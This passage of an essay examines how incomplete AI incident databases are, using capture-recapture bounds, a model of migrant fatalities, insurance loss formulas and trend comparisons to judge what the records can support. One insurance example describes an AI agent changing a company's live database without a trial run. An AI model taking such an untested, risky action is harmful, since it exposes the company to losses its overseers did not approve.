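Sun and colleagues note that cancer registries often combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. AI incident databases could easily have the same problem. For the 18 severe incidents in the database and the 15 in the regulator's file, the formula becomes

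total = 24 + OR × (9 × 6) / 9 = 24 + 6 × OR.

If the odds ratio is between 1 and 5, the total is between 30 and 54, and the database's inclusion probability for severe incidents is between 33% and 60%. Sampling error widens both ranges.

The bounds are reliable only if the true odds ratio falls within the assumed range. In the example with 1,000 incidents, a maximum odds ratio of 5 would give an upper bound of only about 220. The true odds ratio between those lists is about 49, a value that few auditors would think to allow. When both lists rely on news, the number of distinct incidents across them is a safer lower bound, and the data may not support a useful upper bound.

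The auditor can report the association in the same way. If p_severe / p_minor changed by no more than a factor of two between the two years, the true odds ratio is between 0.2 and 0.8. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 0.09 to 1.8. This range includes 1, so the example does not establish negative dependence, even though the original test was statistically significant.

Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a trend if the plausible range for harm or exposure covers more than a factor of 100, or if experts cannot agree on a range. This at least identifies which data someone would need to collect.

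### Estimating missing incidents and their size together

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) comes closest to a complete model of count, size and reporting. It uses a database of deadly incidents run by the International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency. Each record names the sources that reported the incident. Zens and Sigman grouped these sources into international organizations, governments, nongovernmental organizations and the media, and treated each group as a list.

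The model divides incidents into hidden classes. Each class has its own distribution of deaths and its own probability of appearing on each list, and the lists are independent within a class. If a class had a 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of appearing on the four lists, all four would miss 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 25%, of its incidents. The model estimates how many incidents are missing from each class and draws their death tolls from that class's distribution. Some classes can be both deadlier and easier to notice, so the chance that an incident is reported can depend on its death toll.

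The database contained 1,562 incidents and 25,712 deaths from 2014 to 2025. The model's 95% intervals for the true totals were 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. An incident with few deaths had a just over 60% chance of being recorded, compared with roughly 75% for a larger one, so the database is missing a larger share of incidents than of deaths.

These estimates still assume that, within a class, journalists don't copy other sources, and nobody can test this. If they do copy, the model overstates how complete the records are, and its totals are too low. Zens and Sigman also had to assume that the database's staff noted every type of source that reported an incident.

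An analyst could try the same approach on the AIID, whose entries draw on academic articles, legal filings and social media posts as well as news. It would probably work less well because news dominates, contributors have no duty to submit every source, and deaths are much easier to count than most AI harms. The best place to start would be a narrow group of incidents with a clear measure of harm and several kinds of sources, such as deaths that led to both lawsuits and news coverage.

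### The dispute over what the records are good for

Researchers disagree about how much information AI incident records contain. Xu and colleagues make little use of them and estimate losses from scenarios instead, because there are no claims histories for AI agents. They use 31 public cases to set the general scale of losses in dollars, and a public collection of 10,037 cybersecurity incidents to help check that their framework covers the relevant kinds of loss.

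For each task that an agent carries out, their expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a loss, S its size, D the deductible and C the policy limit. The factor v reduces the claim when it is hard to prove that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share that the customer keeps. In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. The model puts the chance of failure at 22% and the amount at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is about $6,450 before any contract terms. The premium is $12,324, mainly because it includes an allowance for extreme losses.

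Scenarios avoid the reporting filter but depend on assumptions. If the true amounts at stake were ten times the assumed amounts, every expected loss would be too low by a factor of ten, although the ranking of tasks by risk might still be correct. Xu and colleagues tested their results with 500 sets of random changes to the assumptions, but they kept the changes within limits, so the test could not detect an error outside those limits. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues regard as support for the labels but not for the dollar amounts. They describe the results as evidence for comparing policies, "not final actuarial rates".

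Simulated scenarios also cannot show whether count and size depend on each other, because this framework builds in a link between them. The same risk score helps determine both the probability of a loss and its size.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that public records are too biased and too coarse for pricing insurance, and that a better database is needed. Many lawsuits settle privately or take years, and public databases include diffuse social harms for which nobody could bring a claim. The researchers want insurers to pool their policyholders' data with public reports, and to record the AI model, estimated loss, cause and technical logs for each incident. Aviation's anonymous reporting systems could serve as a template. But the researchers doubt that AI developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputation, so they also want governments to require disclosure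 of severe incidents.

A database built from insurance policies would include customers without incidents and could measure their exposure, neither of which is possible with news reports alone. It would still cover only companies that buy AI insurance, which may be more or less careful than others. A more serious problem, according to the same researchers, is that AI agents change so quickly that models based on past losses will always lag behind. They recommend also basing prices on performance tests. Insurers would still need loss data to check whether companies with better test results have fewer or smaller losses.

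Mengesha and colleagues defend a more immediate use of public records, which is to compare two periods. As explained earlier, the average inclusion probability, q, cancels out of that comparison if it stays the same. If it changes,

recorded growth = true growth × (q in the later period / q in the earlier period).

A modest change in q cannot reverse a large trend. If the number of entries doubles and q has changed by no more than 20% in either direction, incidents have grown by a factor of between 1.67 and 2.5. If entries increase by only 10%, the same change in q means that incidents could have fallen by as much as 8% or risen by as much as 38%. Trends in AI incident databases are therefore most credible when they are large, cover a short period, and do not span a new reporting law or a change in who contributes.

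Even if q is constant, trends in the size of recorded incidents can be misleading. In the earlier example with 900 small incidents, 100 large ones and 59 entries, the database included 1% of the small incidents and 50% of the large ones. If it later includes 3% and 32% of the same numbers of incidents, it still has 59 entries and q is still 5.9%, so an analyst would correctly conclude that the number of incidents had not changed. But the number of large incidents among the entries has fallen from 50 to 32, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that incidents had become milder.

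The migration data suggest that such offsetting changes can happen in practice. Zens and Sigman found that an incident's overall chance of being recorded was fairly stable from 2014 to 2025. Further analysis suggested that large incidents had become more likely to be recorded, while the average number of deaths per incident had fallen. Using the same method every year does not prevent this, because the reporting that reaches the database can still change.

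### Matching the data to the decision

These positions conflict less once each is tied to the decision it is meant to inform.

| Use of the data | Pricing | Regulation | Research priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading individual entries | Suggests scenarios and policy exclusions | Shows that a kind of harm has occurred | Suggests failures to reproduce and study |
| Trends from a stable source | Too indirect to set a premium | Can justify an investigation or closer monitoring | Can show which harms are outpacing use |
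| Scenario-based sizes | Provisional prices with strict policy limits | Stress tests | Shows where a safeguard might prevent the most loss |
| Purpose-built loss data | Premiums based on actual losses | Estimates of what a rule would save | Shows which causes are most costly |

Pricing is the most demanding use of the data, because an insurer needs to know how large expected losses are, as well as whether they are rising or falling. It cannot estimate their size from a database that includes an unknown share of incidents, or from capture-recapture with two news-based lists, which missed 85% of incidents in the earlier example. Until better data exist, an insurer can reasonably start with scenario-based prices if it caps each payout and revises its assumptions as claims arrive.

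Regulators can often act on less evidence. One well-documented death may be enough to investigate a product, whatever the total number of deaths. For broader decisions, Mengesha and colleagues classify trends by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. An "escalating" trend, in which both are rising, calls for urgent action. A "mitigating" trend, in which exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, calls for continued monitoring. In the invented example, the trend in severe incidents would count as mitigating. That classification would be wrong if the probability that the database includes a severe incident had fallen from 50% to below about 28%, so a regulator should check for such a fall before relaxing any rules.

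Errors matter least when setting research priorities, since a funder who studies the wrong failure for a year can easily change course. But ranking problems by number of entries would favor sudden harms to people whom the English-language press covers. A funder could reserve part of the budget for harms that databases are likely to miss, and pay for surveys or access to company logs to find out how common those harms are.
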